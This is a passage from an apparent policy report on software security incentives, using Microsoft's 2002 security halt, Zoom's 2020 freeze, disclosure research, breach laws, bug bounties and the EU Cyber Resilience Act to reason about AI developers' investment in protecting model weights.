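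Underinvestment is therefore the most likely explanation where a developer has not fully reached SL3, and where its safeguards are far behind those its competitors already use. Whether developers are underinvesting in SL4 depends on how much damage a stolen model would do before others caught up, which the developers can estimate best. They have warned repeatedly that their next models could be much more dangerous than the current ones. If they believe this, they should expect SL4 to be worth its cost soon, even if it costs too much for today's models. Because SL4 takes years to reach, they would then have a reason to start before the more dangerous models exist.

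## How Microsoft and Zoom came to put security first

Microsoft stopped adding features for about two months in 2002 to work on security, and Zoom did the same for 90 days in 2020. No law or court had ordered them to. Their cases can help identify the pressures that make a technology company spend more on security, if we separate what happened before each decision from what happened afterwards.

### From Code Red to the Gates memo

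In July 2001 a worm called Code Red attacked Internet Information Server (IIS), the Microsoft program that many companies used to run their websites. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another. Code Red infected more than 300,000 computers in two weeks, including some at the US Departments of Defense and Justice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software*. In September a second worm, Nimda, spread through IIS, email and shared files.

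The consultancy Gartner then advised companies hit by both worms to look immediately for alternatives to IIS, such as Apache, which is free, or iPlanet, from Sun and Netscape. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001), Gartner analyst John Pescatore acknowledged that those programs had flaws too, but said IIS needed patches "almost weekly". Gartner seldom advised clients against a particular product, according to eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*. Microsoft replied that IIS was as secure as its competitors and that Nimda had not hurt customers who had installed the free patches.

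Some of Microsoft's engineers had already begun to change how they worked. In autumn 2001 the team behind .NET, a new platform for online services, paused development to look for security flaws. Michael Howard, a security specialist at Microsoft, recalls the pause in the company's collection of memories for the twentieth anniversary of its shift to putting security first. In December 2001 Howard spent two hours explaining software flaws to Bill Gates, the company's chairman.

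On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates sent a memo telling all Microsoft employees to put fixing security problems ahead of adding features when they had to choose. He gave a commercial reason, writing that new features wouldn't matter "unless customers trust our software". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo in full.

Customers had reason to doubt Gates's memo. Microsoft had announced two security programmes in 2001 and gone back to prioritising ease of use each time, according to *Gates* (Fisher, 2002). The halt in Windows development that followed the memo is better evidence of Microsoft's commitment, because it was expensive. In February 2002 the Windows division stopped writing new code so that its engineers could take security training and review old code. Microsoft expected this to take 30 days, but it took nearly twice as long, occupied more than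 8,500 engineers and cost over $100 million, according to Gates's figures in *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* (Olavsrud, 2002). In March Microsoft also delayed its next server system, which it released in April 2003 as Windows Server 2003, according to eWeek's timeline. The teams behind its database, email server and Office programs held similar reviews in the summer of 2002.

A year after the memo, Russ Cooper, the security specialist who had alerted Microsoft to Code Red, thought Gates was serious but marketing still dominated the company, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). That same month, a worm called Slammer infected tens of thousands of machines within minutes, although Microsoft had released a patch months earlier. Steve Lipner, who led the security work, said in TechSpective's *The Business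 World Owes A Lot To Microsoft Trustworthy Computing* that Slammer convinced him the company needed a permanent programme. In 2004 Microsoft made that programme, the Security Development Lifecycle, compulsory for most of its products.

### What the Security Development Lifecycle requires

Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, set out what a team has to do at each stage.

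| Stage | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Training | Teach every engineer about security each year |
| Requirements | Get an adviser from the central security team and agree on security goals |
| Design | List the parts of the program that attackers could reach, and work out how they might do harm and what would stop them (threat modelling) |
| Implementation | Follow safe coding rules, scan the code with automated tools, feed the program malformed data (fuzzing) and review the code by hand |
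| Verification | Once the features are complete, review new and inherited code again |
| Release | Undergo a Final Security Review by the central team, two to six months before the software is finished |
| Support | Fix the flaws that outsiders report, find out why the process missed them and improve it |

Suppose a team is writing a program that opens photographs sent by email. While designing it, the team would notice that a stranger can control everything in the file, so the code that reads files needs the most care. They would also deny the program permission to change the rest of the computer, to limit the damage if an attacker gets through. During implementation, they would use a fuzzing tool to feed the program thousands of damaged photographs, because a file that crashes it may reveal a flaw that an attacker could use.

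People who don't have a product to ship do the final review. If they find a pattern of flaws, the product team is supposed to go back to the stage that failed instead of just fixing those flaws. Lipner and Howard's colleagues considered threat modelling the most valuable step. They didn't think a company could make software secure by hiring people to break into the finished product. Such testing finds fewer flaws than the earlier steps and finds them late.

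The process applies to software that handles personal data, connects to a network or serves organisations. In *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005), Howard said this covered about 90% of Microsoft's products. Games for very young children were among the exceptions.

Putting security first also inconvenienced customers. In his November 2002 speech *Trustworthy Computing*, Craig Mundie, the executive in charge of the initiative, said that business customers used to ask Microsoft to turn security features off so that their older programs would keep working (Mundie, 2002). Microsoft would now accept breaking some of those programs, he said. The company also began to turn off features that most people didn't need, which it had previously left on so that customers would discover them.

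### Whether the software became more secure

Most of the published evidence is counts of security bulletins, the notices Microsoft issues when it fixes flaws. Microsoft supplied the figures for 320 days and for the two service packs (large collections of fixes), and Naraine reported the figures for a full year.

| Comparison | Period | Bulletins before | Bulletins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 (serious flaws only) | First 320 days on sale | 40 | 9 |
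| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 (serious flaws only) | First year on sale | 62 | 24 |
| SQL Server 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 15 months each | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 21 months each | 7 | 1 |

Windows Server 2003 had 78% fewer serious security bulletins than Windows 2000 in the first 320 days after release, but only 61% fewer in the first full year. If Microsoft counted the same way both times, 15 of the 24 bulletins for Windows Server 2003 came out in the last 45 days of that year. Microsoft also decided which flaws deserved a bulletin and how serious they were. It had no formal severity scale when it released Windows 2000, so it graded those flaws later.

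Flaws are normally slow to appear in new software. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs. In 62% of them, the first flaw took longer to find after release than the second took after the first. They conclude that early discoveries depend more on how well attackers know a program than on its quality. But Windows 2000 was also new in its first year, so unfamiliarity could explain the whole improvement only if attackers knew Windows Server 2003 much less well. Unfamiliarity is an even weaker explanation for SQL Server and Exchange, which attackers already knew when the service packs came out, although the evidence for those two programs is limited by small numbers.

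First-year counts also miss flaws that take years to find. Colorado State University (2006) reported that researchers had counted 250 flaws in Windows 2000 more than six years after its release, and its model predicted an eventual total of 294 to 410. Some flaws survived the new process because they were in old code. In 2007 attackers used one in the Windows code that displays animated cursors. Howard explained in Enterprise Systems Journal's *Why Vista Was Vulnerable to Animated Cursors* (2007) that Microsoft had banned some risky programming functions and replaced more than 140,000 uses of them, but had not banned the function behind this flaw.

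The US National Security Agency found in an evaluation of Windows 7 that the number of Microsoft flaws in a public database had declined since the company adopted the process. The agency's preliminary analysis credited the process with helping to make Windows 7 more secure, according to Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade*. Not everyone trusts such counts, though. When Microsoft reported in 2007 that Windows Vista had fewer flaws than its rivals, the independent analyst Michael Cherry called the comparison "meaningless" in Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Vista Has Fewest Vulnerabilities at 6Month Mark* (2007).

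The improvement appears in several products and the NSA saw it too, so Microsoft's software probably became more secure. But the counts are too rough to show by how much, and they measure flaws, not the damage attackers did by exploiting them.

### Why Microsoft changed

The threat of losing business customers is the best-supported explanation. The threat came before the memo, and Gartner had named specific products that customers could switch to. Howard recalls that the worms led some customers to reconsider IIS. In February 2002, Mundie told the RSA 2002 Conference that Nimda and the terrorist attacks of September 2001 had created a demand for security that Microsoft had never seen before (Mundie, 2002).

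The order of Microsoft's work fits this explanation. It began with .NET, which competed with Sun's Java, and delayed its server system, which competed with the free Linux operating system. The Apache web server already ran more websites than Microsoft's own, IIS. On desktop computers, where few customers had a practical alternative to Windows, Microsoft waited until August 2004 to release the update that turned on Windows XP's firewall by default. But worms had also done much of their damage through servers, so Microsoft might have started there even without rivals.

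Microsoft also needed trust for its future business. It intended .NET to bring in revenue from online services, and Gates wrote that people wouldn't use .NET unless they trusted it. Even in markets without strong rivals, a new version of Windows had to compete with the one customers already owned. Mundie explained that Microsoft used to be paid only when people bought again, so it added as many features as it could. It had recently begun moving large customers to recurring payments. A vendor paid this way relies less on new features to make sales and has more to lose when a customer leaves.

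Support costs probably mattered as well. Route Fifty reports that Matt Thomlinson, a Microsoft security executive, remembered one Windows XP flaw prompting so many calls that the company bused engineers to its call centre, many of them from the team building the next Windows. This weakens the economic case for releasing early and fixing later, because the cost of answering calls, unlike the cost of writing a patch, grows with the number of customers who call. Insecurity was also delaying new products, although releasing early was supposed to avoid delays. Microsoft did not publish its support costs, so we can't compare them with the sales it feared losing.

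Pressure from government buyers came too late to have prompted Microsoft's memo. In a March 2002 news story recirculated by Information Security News, John Gilligan, the US Air Force's chief information officer, warned Microsoft that it could lose his business. He controlled a technology budget of $6 billion a year. The Air Force was spending more on patching software than on buying it, according to SC Media's *How to cut patchwork and save a cool 100m*. The Air Force later agreed to a contract with Microsoft worth roughly $500 million and covering about 525,000 computers. Gilligan called security the "major driver" of that deal in the U.S. Air Force's *New agreement will strengthen network security*. Such a customer could help keep the new policy in place.

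Insurers had little influence. In 2001 the underwriter J.S. Wurzler began charging clients that used Microsoft's IIS web server up to 15% more, partly because it found that administrators of Microsoft systems changed jobs more often and might leave patches uninstalled. eWeek found no other insurer that planned to do the same. Chubb, a much larger insurer, still judged each customer's security as a whole.

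Microsoft could afford the halt because it dominated its market. The halt cost $100 million, less than a day and a half of the company's revenue that year. That is about $12,000 per engineer, which would cover two months' pay but not sales lost through the delay. Those losses were probably modest because most customers would wait for the next Windows. By contrast, at the rate of decline that Zhang and colleagues measured, a leading AI model released two months late would lose more than 40% of its lifetime revenue if the market stayed the same size. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 lasted about two weeks or less.

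But dominance can't explain why Microsoft changed when it did, because the company had already been dominant for years while it, as Schneier put it, "ignored security". Damage to customers wasn't enough either. In 2000 the ILOVEYOU worm spread around the world through Microsoft's email program, Outlook, and the company changed Outlook without stopping work on everything else. In 2001 Microsoft faced repeated attacks, had business customers who had alternatives, and had a new product that depended on trust.

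Liability was not among the main causes. Software licences already protected Microsoft from most claims. When eWeek's *Trusting in Microsoft* (2002) asked Mundie whether software makers might face product liability in the next 10 or 20 years, he said it was possible but would slow innovation. Fear of future laws may have encouraged the change, but it plays a much smaller role in the executives' accounts than customers' trust.

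Much of this story comes from Microsoft, so those accounts need some caution. Its executives had an incentive to say they were listening to customers, and the later histories come from people who ran the programme they celebrate. Gartner's advice, the insurer's surcharge and the Air Force's warning are more reliable because they came from outsiders at the time. They confirm that customers were putting pressure on Microsoft, but not how its executives weighed that pressure against other concerns.

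### Zoom's 90-day halt

Zoom had far less control of its market than Microsoft had of its own. Its video-meeting service competed with Microsoft Teams, Google Meet and Cisco's Webex, and people could switch by clicking a different link. When the pandemic closed offices and schools, daily participants in Zoom meetings rose from about 10 million in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020. Strangers began disrupting meetings with abuse or pornography. Journalists reported that Zoom's meetings lacked the end-to-end encryption it advertised, which would have prevented even Zoom from listening in.

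On 1 April Eric Yuan, Zoom's founder and chief executive, apologised and froze new features for 90 days so that all the company's engineers could work on safety and privacy. A few days earlier, SpaceX had told its employees to stop using Zoom. New York's attorney general had also written to the company on 30 March with questions about its security, so it faced some legal pressure too. New York City's schools, Taiwan's government and Google announced bans or restrictions in the week or so after the freeze began. Most of the famous bans therefore can't have caused Yuan's decision, though he could probably see that more were coming.

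Zoom turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default for many users, strengthened its encryption and bought Keybase, an encryption company. New York's schools allowed Zoom again in May. In October, after the freeze had ended, Zoom began offering end-to-end encryption to paying and free users. There are no before-and-after counts like Microsoft's, so most of the evidence is about what Zoom did, with little on how many attacks this prevented.

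Zoom, too, had responded more narrowly to an earlier problem. In July 2019 a researcher revealed that Zoom had installed a hidden program on Apple computers, which let people join meetings with one click but could also let a malicious website turn on their cameras. Zoom defended the program, then removed it and kept developing new features. Less than a year later, it faced public failures, a surge in users and large customers ready to leave.

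Zoom was able to freeze new features for a different reason from Microsoft. It had strong rivals, but people wanted video meetings so urgently that it hardly needed new features to grow. Its revenue from May to July 2020, which included two months of the freeze, was more than four times that of a year earlier.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted after both companies had begun to put security first. In November 2020 it announced a settlement with Zoom over allegations that the company had misled users about its encryption since at least 2016. The settlement required Zoom to maintain a security programme and undergo an outside assessment every two years, but imposed no fine. Two of the five commissioners dissented. Microsoft had accepted a similar settlement over its claims about Passport, a login service, in August 2002, seven months after Gates's memo.

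*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) uses Zoom as its case study of auditing and certification. The assessments that the FTC required may have helped Zoom's new practices last, but they came too late to cause the freeze.

### Whether Microsoft's change lasted

Microsoft kept the Security Development Lifecycle and adapted it to online services. But in 2014 it dissolved Trustworthy Computing as a separate group and moved much of its work into other divisions.

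In May 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the Microsoft-hosted email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. They had obtained a digital key from 2016 that let them forge logins. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the attack, using detailed activity records available only to customers who paid extra.

In 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and outside experts that investigated major attacks for the US government, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. It judged the company's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul. The board recalled Gates's memo and recommended that Microsoft's leaders consider setting new features aside until they had made substantial security improvements.

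The Security Development Lifecycle began as a way to write safer software, while the 2023 attack depended on a key that Microsoft should have replaced years before. The lapse therefore doesn't mean that the 2002 reforms had failed at their original task. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, had pointed out in Microsoft's anniversary collection that cloud services made the company responsible for running software securely as well as developing it securely. Protecting model weights is similar to running software, because a developer has to guard them for as long as they are dangerous.

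Customers had also lost some of their power over Microsoft. In 2001 a company could replace IIS with Apache on one server at a time. By 2023 many organisations kept their email, documents and logins with Microsoft, and moving all of them could take years. Customers who hadn't paid for the detailed records might not know that somebody had read their email. These changes probably weakened Microsoft's incentive to maintain security, though we can't tell from the Board's findings how much they contributed.

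Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, after the attack but before the Board's report, and expanded it in May 2024. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security over other priorities, much as Gates had, and the company tied part of its top executives' pay to security. In September 2024 Microsoft reported that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the initiative. By then it had also delayed Recall, a feature that stores images of a user's screen, after researchers showed how easily an intruder could read them. The delay is better evidence than Nadella's message that Microsoft's priorities had changed, because the company had made Recall a selling point of its new computers.

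The results are less certain. In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after its first patches failed to fully close the flaws. SharePoint is an old product, so the flaws may reflect past neglect more than current practice, but the inadequate patches were recent work. The initiative was still running in 2026, and Microsoft's own progress reports are the main account of what it has achieved. The Board can't check them, because the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

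### What the two cases share

Comparing Microsoft in 2001 and Zoom in 2020 with Microsoft before the 2023 attack helps separate the conditions that prompted change from those that only made it possible.

| Condition | Microsoft, 2001–02 | Zoom, 2020 | Microsoft before the 2023 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers could see the failures | Yes, worms disrupted their computers | Yes, strangers interrupted their meetings | Often not |
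| Customers could leave | Yes for web servers, hardly for desktop Windows | Yes, within days | Not quickly |
| New business depended on trust | Yes, especially .NET | Yes, especially schools, companies and governments | Yes, but cloud sales kept growing |
| The company could afford a pause | Yes, because of its dominance | Yes, because demand was soaring | Yes |
| A legal penalty came first | No | No | No |

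Microsoft could have afforded a pause before 2023 as easily as in 2002, so having the money was not enough to make it pause. The clearest differences are that customers in 2001 and 2020 could see the failures and could switch to competitors. At both Microsoft and Zoom, the pause was also backed by a founder who could overrule managers with products to ship. That may have sped up the changes, but Gates had held the same power throughout the years when Microsoft neglected security.

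Three episodes are too few to establish a rule, and people remember Microsoft and Zoom partly because they changed. Other companies may have faced similar pressure and done nothing. The victims in both cases were mostly customers. Code Red used infected servers to attack the White House website, but Microsoft feared losing the companies that owned those servers. Neither case shows whether a company would stop work to protect people who have never used its products.

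## Disclosure, breach laws and product rules for software

Microsoft and Zoom changed after public failures of a size few software companies experience. Other pressures affected the whole industry, as researchers published flaws, investors reacted to bad news, and governments made rules about stolen data and about the software they bought or allowed on the market. Economists have measured the effects of several of these pressures, usually by how quickly vendors fixed flaws or how far share prices fell, and seldom by how much vendors spent on security.

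### Publishing flaws

Vulnerability disclosure means telling the vendor, and later the public, about a security flaw. Someone who finds a flaw can tell only the vendor, publish it at once, or tell the vendor and set a date for publication. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes researchers' reports on to vendors, normally publishes after 45 days even if there is no patch. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' software, generally allows 90 days.

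A deadline for publishing a flaw makes delay more expensive for the vendor. Suppose a quick patch costs $500,000, while fixing the flaw in the next scheduled release costs $100,000. If the flaw stays secret, criminals have a 5% chance of finding and exploiting it before that release. An attack would cost the vendor $2 million in lost business and its customers $20 million. The vendor waits because waiting costs it only $200,000 on average, although the average cost to the vendor and its customers together is $1.2 million. If a researcher is going to publish the flaw before the scheduled release, an attack becomes almost certain and waiting costs the vendor about $2.1 million. The vendor now prefers the quick patch, and if it meets the deadline, its customers have a patch available when the flaw is published.

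Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2005), in *An Empirical Analysis of Vendor Response to Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, measured this effect with records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that listed flaws. They found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The 2010 version in *Information Systems Research* gives the main result as a nearly two-and-a-half-fold rise in the chance of a patch at any given moment, which is the same size of effect, since 137% more means 2.37 times as much. Its abstract doesn't repeat the 29 days, so the 137% is the safer figure to cite.

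The 137% is an increase in the chance that a vendor releases a patch on any given day, not in the number of flaws vendors eventually fix. For example, if the daily chance is 2%, a patch takes 50 days on average. A 137% increase raises the chance to 4.74% and cuts the average to about 21 days.

The raw data seem to contradict this result. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, plotted the study's records for 2001 to 2003 and found that public flaws went unpatched for longer than those known only to the vendor. Severity may explain this, because finders may take more care to keep dangerous flaws secret, and Arora and colleagues found that vendors patch severe flaws faster. Their estimate adjusts for severity and other recorded differences between flaws, but not for unrecorded ones, so we can be more confident that disclosure speeds up patches than in the 137% figure.

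Later experience with deadlines fits the result. According to Google, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix flaws that Project Zero reported in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. Google had no comparison group, so vendors may have become faster for other reasons.

Publishing a flaw before there is a patch puts users at risk. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) found that vendors responded quickly to instant disclosure, but that disclosure also increased attacks, although these became less frequent over time. With the patching times above, instant disclosure exposes users to a known flaw for 21 days, while secrecy exposes them to a hidden one for 50. Before the patch arrives, instant disclosure therefore does less harm only if a hidden flaw is more than 42% as dangerous per day as a published one.

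Most hidden flaws are probably much less dangerous than that, because criminals have to find them first. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), RAND estimated that outsiders would discover and disclose about 6% of a stock of secret flaws within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris put the rate of rediscovery at 15% to 20% in *Taking Stock* (2017). AI tools that search code for flaws should raise these rates, since criminals can run much the same tools as researchers. At the 2017 rates, disclosing a flaw immediately is worse than giving vendors a deadline, which gives them a reason to hurry while the flaw is still secret.

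How much a researcher publishes about a flaw also matters. A description warns users, but working attack code saves criminals from having to write it. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that two security research firms, Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, analyzed 473 exploited flaws. They found that attack code published before a patch gave criminals a head start but didn't make companies that use the software fix the problem more urgently. Those companies can't install a patch until the vendor writes it. Arora and colleagues studied how fast vendors write patches, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

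### How investors react

Disclosure might also hurt a vendor by lowering its share price. Economists measure this effect with an event study. They estimate how the vendor's shares would normally have moved, for example from their usual relationship with the whole market, and compare that with how they actually moved around the announcement. If the shares usually follow the market but rise only 0.4% when the market rises 1%, economists attribute the difference of 0.6 percentage points to the announcement.

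Telang and Wattal applied the method to software vendors in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007). They studied 147 announcements about 18 listed vendors between 1999 and 2004. On average, the vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value, or $860 million. The loss was larger when the flaw was severe, when the vendor had no patch ready and when it faced more competition. These losses would give vendors a reason to write safer code and to patch flaws before they are published.

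The $860 million implies an average vendor worth more than $140 billion, so a few very large companies dominate that figure. The loss also can't be permanent for every flaw. At 0.6% each, Microsoft's 62 serious bulletins in Windows 2000's first year would have wiped out about 31% of the company's value because of one product. Investors probably expect a steady flow of flaws and react only to unusual ones, or the price soon recovers.

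In *Is the Market Value of Software Vendors Affected by Software Vulnerability Announcements?*, Spanos, Angelis and Kosmidou (2017) later examined 75 announcements from 2014 and found a smaller fall, so slight that they couldn't distinguish it from chance. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference from Telang and Wattal's result. If a vendor's shares randomly moved by about 1.5% a day, 75 unrelated announcements would usually be enough to detect an average fall of 0.6%.

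Investors also seem to react less to breaches than they used to. *Cyber risk and the cross-section of stock returns* (2024) cites a 2011 study by Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, which found that breach news lowered share prices but that the effect had weakened over time. It also cites a 2017 study that found an average fall of 0.37% after a data breach. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025) found that the shares of smaller companies fell significantly further than those of large companies after disclosures of serious incidents.

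Event studies have limits that more data can't remove. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that they measure what investors expect an incident to cost rather than its actual cost, and that they omit unannounced breaches. New disclosure laws also change which breaches become public, so a weaker share-price reaction in later years may partly reflect a different mix of incidents. Share prices are therefore weak evidence that insecurity cost vendors much, particularly after the early 2000s.

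### Telling people that their data are gone

Breach-notification laws require an organisation that loses people's personal data to tell those people. California's law took effect in 2003, 45 states had one by the end of 2009, and all 50 have one now. The laws apply to the companies that hold data, most of which buy software instead of making it. They affect software vendors only indirectly, when a company embarrassed by having to notify many people of a breach demands safer products.

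Notification could reduce identity theft in two ways. People who know that a thief has their details can close accounts or freeze their credit records. Companies may also improve their security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of notifying people, and only this second effect corrects underinvestment.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. They used six-month counts of identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from all 50 states between 2002 and 2009. Because states adopted their laws at different times, the researchers could test whether complaints grew more slowly in a state after its law took effect than in states that had no law yet. They controlled for permanent differences between states, nationwide trends, income, unemployment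 and other kinds of fraud.

The comparison would mislead if states passed laws because identity theft was getting worse, but Romanosky and colleagues found that states with more identity theft did not adopt laws sooner or pass them faster. Chance played a large part in the timing. A sponsor of California's law attributed its passage partly to a spelling error and an unrelated concern with digital signatures.

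The estimate changed a lot as the researchers added data. Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, reported that their first version, covering 2002 to 2007, found a fall of only about 2%. The effect in that version was statistically insignificant, according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*. A later manuscript put it at 5.7%. The laws may have needed time to work, but an estimate that changes this much should be treated with caution. Complaints also don't reliably show whether a breach caused the theft. In one survey, 56% of victims didn't know how the thief had got their details.

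Aniket Kesari of New York University later found that the effect depends on what a law requires. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, requiring companies only to tell consumers had little effect, while requiring them to notify state regulators as well cut reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that also required notices about low-risk breaches raised reports by 4%. People who get too many letters may stop reading them, or the letters may prompt more people to complain. The effect of notifying regulators suggests that companies worry more about officials who can investigate them than about customers.

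Customers seem to have forgiven Home Depot, the largest American home-improvement chain, after it disclosed in September 2014 that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers through malware on its tills. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) used 20 weeks of debit-card sales from one large bank to compare 188 Home Depot stores that had a branch of Lowe's, its main rival, within three miles to 114 that didn't. Angry customers could switch more easily at the first group of stores, so sales there should have fallen further. The paper found no evidence that they did, and concluded that fear of losing customers may not be a reason for companies to improve their security.

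The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 10% difference between the two groups. The data on visits are more informative, and make a relative fall of more than about 5% unlikely. But the comparison would also miss a drop in spending that was similar at all of the stores, whether or not there was a Lowe's nearby. Home Depot did pay at least $179 million, about 0.2% of its annual revenue, in settlements with card companies, banks and customers. Most of that went to businesses that could prove their losses from the breach.

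### Paying people who find flaws

A bug bounty is a payment to an outsider who reports a flaw privately. Netscape offered the first well-known one for its browser in 1995, and Google began paying for flaws in Chrome in 2010. Vendors usually offer bounties voluntarily and set the conditions. The finder typically has to test only the products the vendor lists, leave other people's data alone and keep the flaw secret until there is a patch. In return, many vendors promise not to sue.

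*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) measured what Google and Mozilla got from paying bounties for browser flaws. Over three years, Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome (roughly $1,200 each), and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox (roughly $3,000 each). The bounties accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security notices and 24% of those in Firefox's. Each programme cost about as much as employing one security researcher, who would probably have found far fewer flaws.

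The American government got similar value. In 2016 the Department of Defense invited about 1,400 people to attack some of its public websites and received 138 valid reports of flaws. The trial cost $150,000, while the defence secretary estimated that an ordinary security review would have cost more than $1 million. In 2020 the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered civilian agencies to publish rules for outsiders who report flaws, but didn't require agencies to pay them.

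These figures show that bounties are a cheap way to find flaws, but not that they make careless vendors take more care. A vendor that offers a bounty has already decided to fix what people find. Bounties can even reduce the pressure on a vendor to fix a flaw, because a finder who accepts money in return for silence may not be able to publish the flaw if the vendor never patches it.

Vulnerability reports also take time to read. In January 2026 the volunteers behind curl, a data-transfer program built into billions of devices, announced the end of their bug bounty after being overwhelmed by worthless reports, many written with AI. A large vendor can hire people to sort the reports, but a small project may have to choose between reading them and fixing flaws.

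### What the American government requires when it buys

The American government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, so its purchasing rules can influence products that everyone uses. A vendor that rewrites its software to satisfy the government will normally sell the safer version to other customers too. The Air Force used its buying power on Microsoft this way, but it negotiated only for itself, and general purchasing rules came much later.

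In 2020 the American government discovered that Russian spies had broken into several of its departments through a compromised update to SolarWinds software. President Biden ordered stricter purchasing rules in May 2021, and in September 2022 his budget office told agencies to get a signed statement from the makers of the software they used. The standard form, which CISA released in March 2024, asked vendors to confirm that they protected the systems they built software on, tracked where its components came from, checked it for flaws and gave outsiders a way to report them. Much of this resembles Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle.

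The statement described how a vendor worked, not how secure its product was, and nobody routinely checked it. In January 2025 President Biden issued an order that would have made vendors submit supporting evidence to CISA, but President Trump cancelled that requirement in June. In January 2026 the budget office also withdrew the general requirement that agencies collect these statements, calling it unproven and burdensome. Each agency now decides what to ask of its suppliers based on the risk, and may still use the old form.

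The word "unproven" is partly fair, since nobody has measured whether the statements made software safer. But the requirement applied to all software for only about 16 months after its final deadline in September 2024, which was hardly long enough to find out. Withdrawing it also removes one of its main advantages, which was that every agency asked for the same thing, so a vendor couldn't ignore one demanding buyer and sell to the rest.

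A vendor that misleads the government about security can be liable under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for public money. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold agencies machines with insecure software while claiming to meet security standards. It did not admit liability. These cases depend on a statement that can be shown to be false, so there may be fewer of them if vendors make fewer written promises.

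### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further than any purchasing rule by setting minimum security requirements for nearly all digital products on the EU market. It covers "products with digital elements". *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives baby monitors, smartwatches, apps and computer programs as examples. The act generally excludes services that people use only through a website, but it includes remote processing that a product needs to work.

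The Act became law in December 2024, and its duties apply in stages.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that will assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | All other duties, including secure design and updates |

From December 2027, a manufacturer must assess its product's security risks and design the product to address them. It may not release a product with known exploitable flaws, and must ship it with secure default settings. It must list the product's software components, accept reports from outsiders, and fix flaws without delay and free of charge. It must keep doing so for at least five years, unless people will normally use the product for less time. Most manufacturers will assess their own products, but riskier products, such as firewalls, need an outside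 assessor.

A manufacturer that breaks the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €250 million for a vendor with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million, or three quarters of annual turnover, for one with a turnover of €20 million. Authorities are supposed to consider a company's size, so a small firm is unlikely to be fined that much, but the threat is still proportionally greater for small firms. A national authority can also order an unsafe product off the market, which may deter a large vendor more than the fine.

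The Act mostly spares people who write open-source software without trying to make money from it. Companies that build their code into commercial products are responsible for those products. They must report any flaw they find in the code to its maintainers, and share the fix if they write one. This reduces free riding among companies that rely on the same component. Foundations that support open-source projects used in business have lighter duties and face no fines. The Act calls these foundations stewards.

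Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are already using and incidents that severely affect a product's security. They report through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty also covers products they sold before that date. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the steps.

1. Within 24 hours of learning of the event, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
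2. Within 72 hours of learning of it, the manufacturer sends a fuller notification with a first assessment.
3. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month of the fuller notification.

The report goes to a national incident response team, usually in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU establishment. That team passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, and ENISA normally gets a copy at once. A report sent to the wrong team may be invalid, in which case the manufacturer has to file again (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The first version of the reporting platform works only in English, and staff have to enter each report by hand. Open-source stewards don't have to report until 11 December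 2027.

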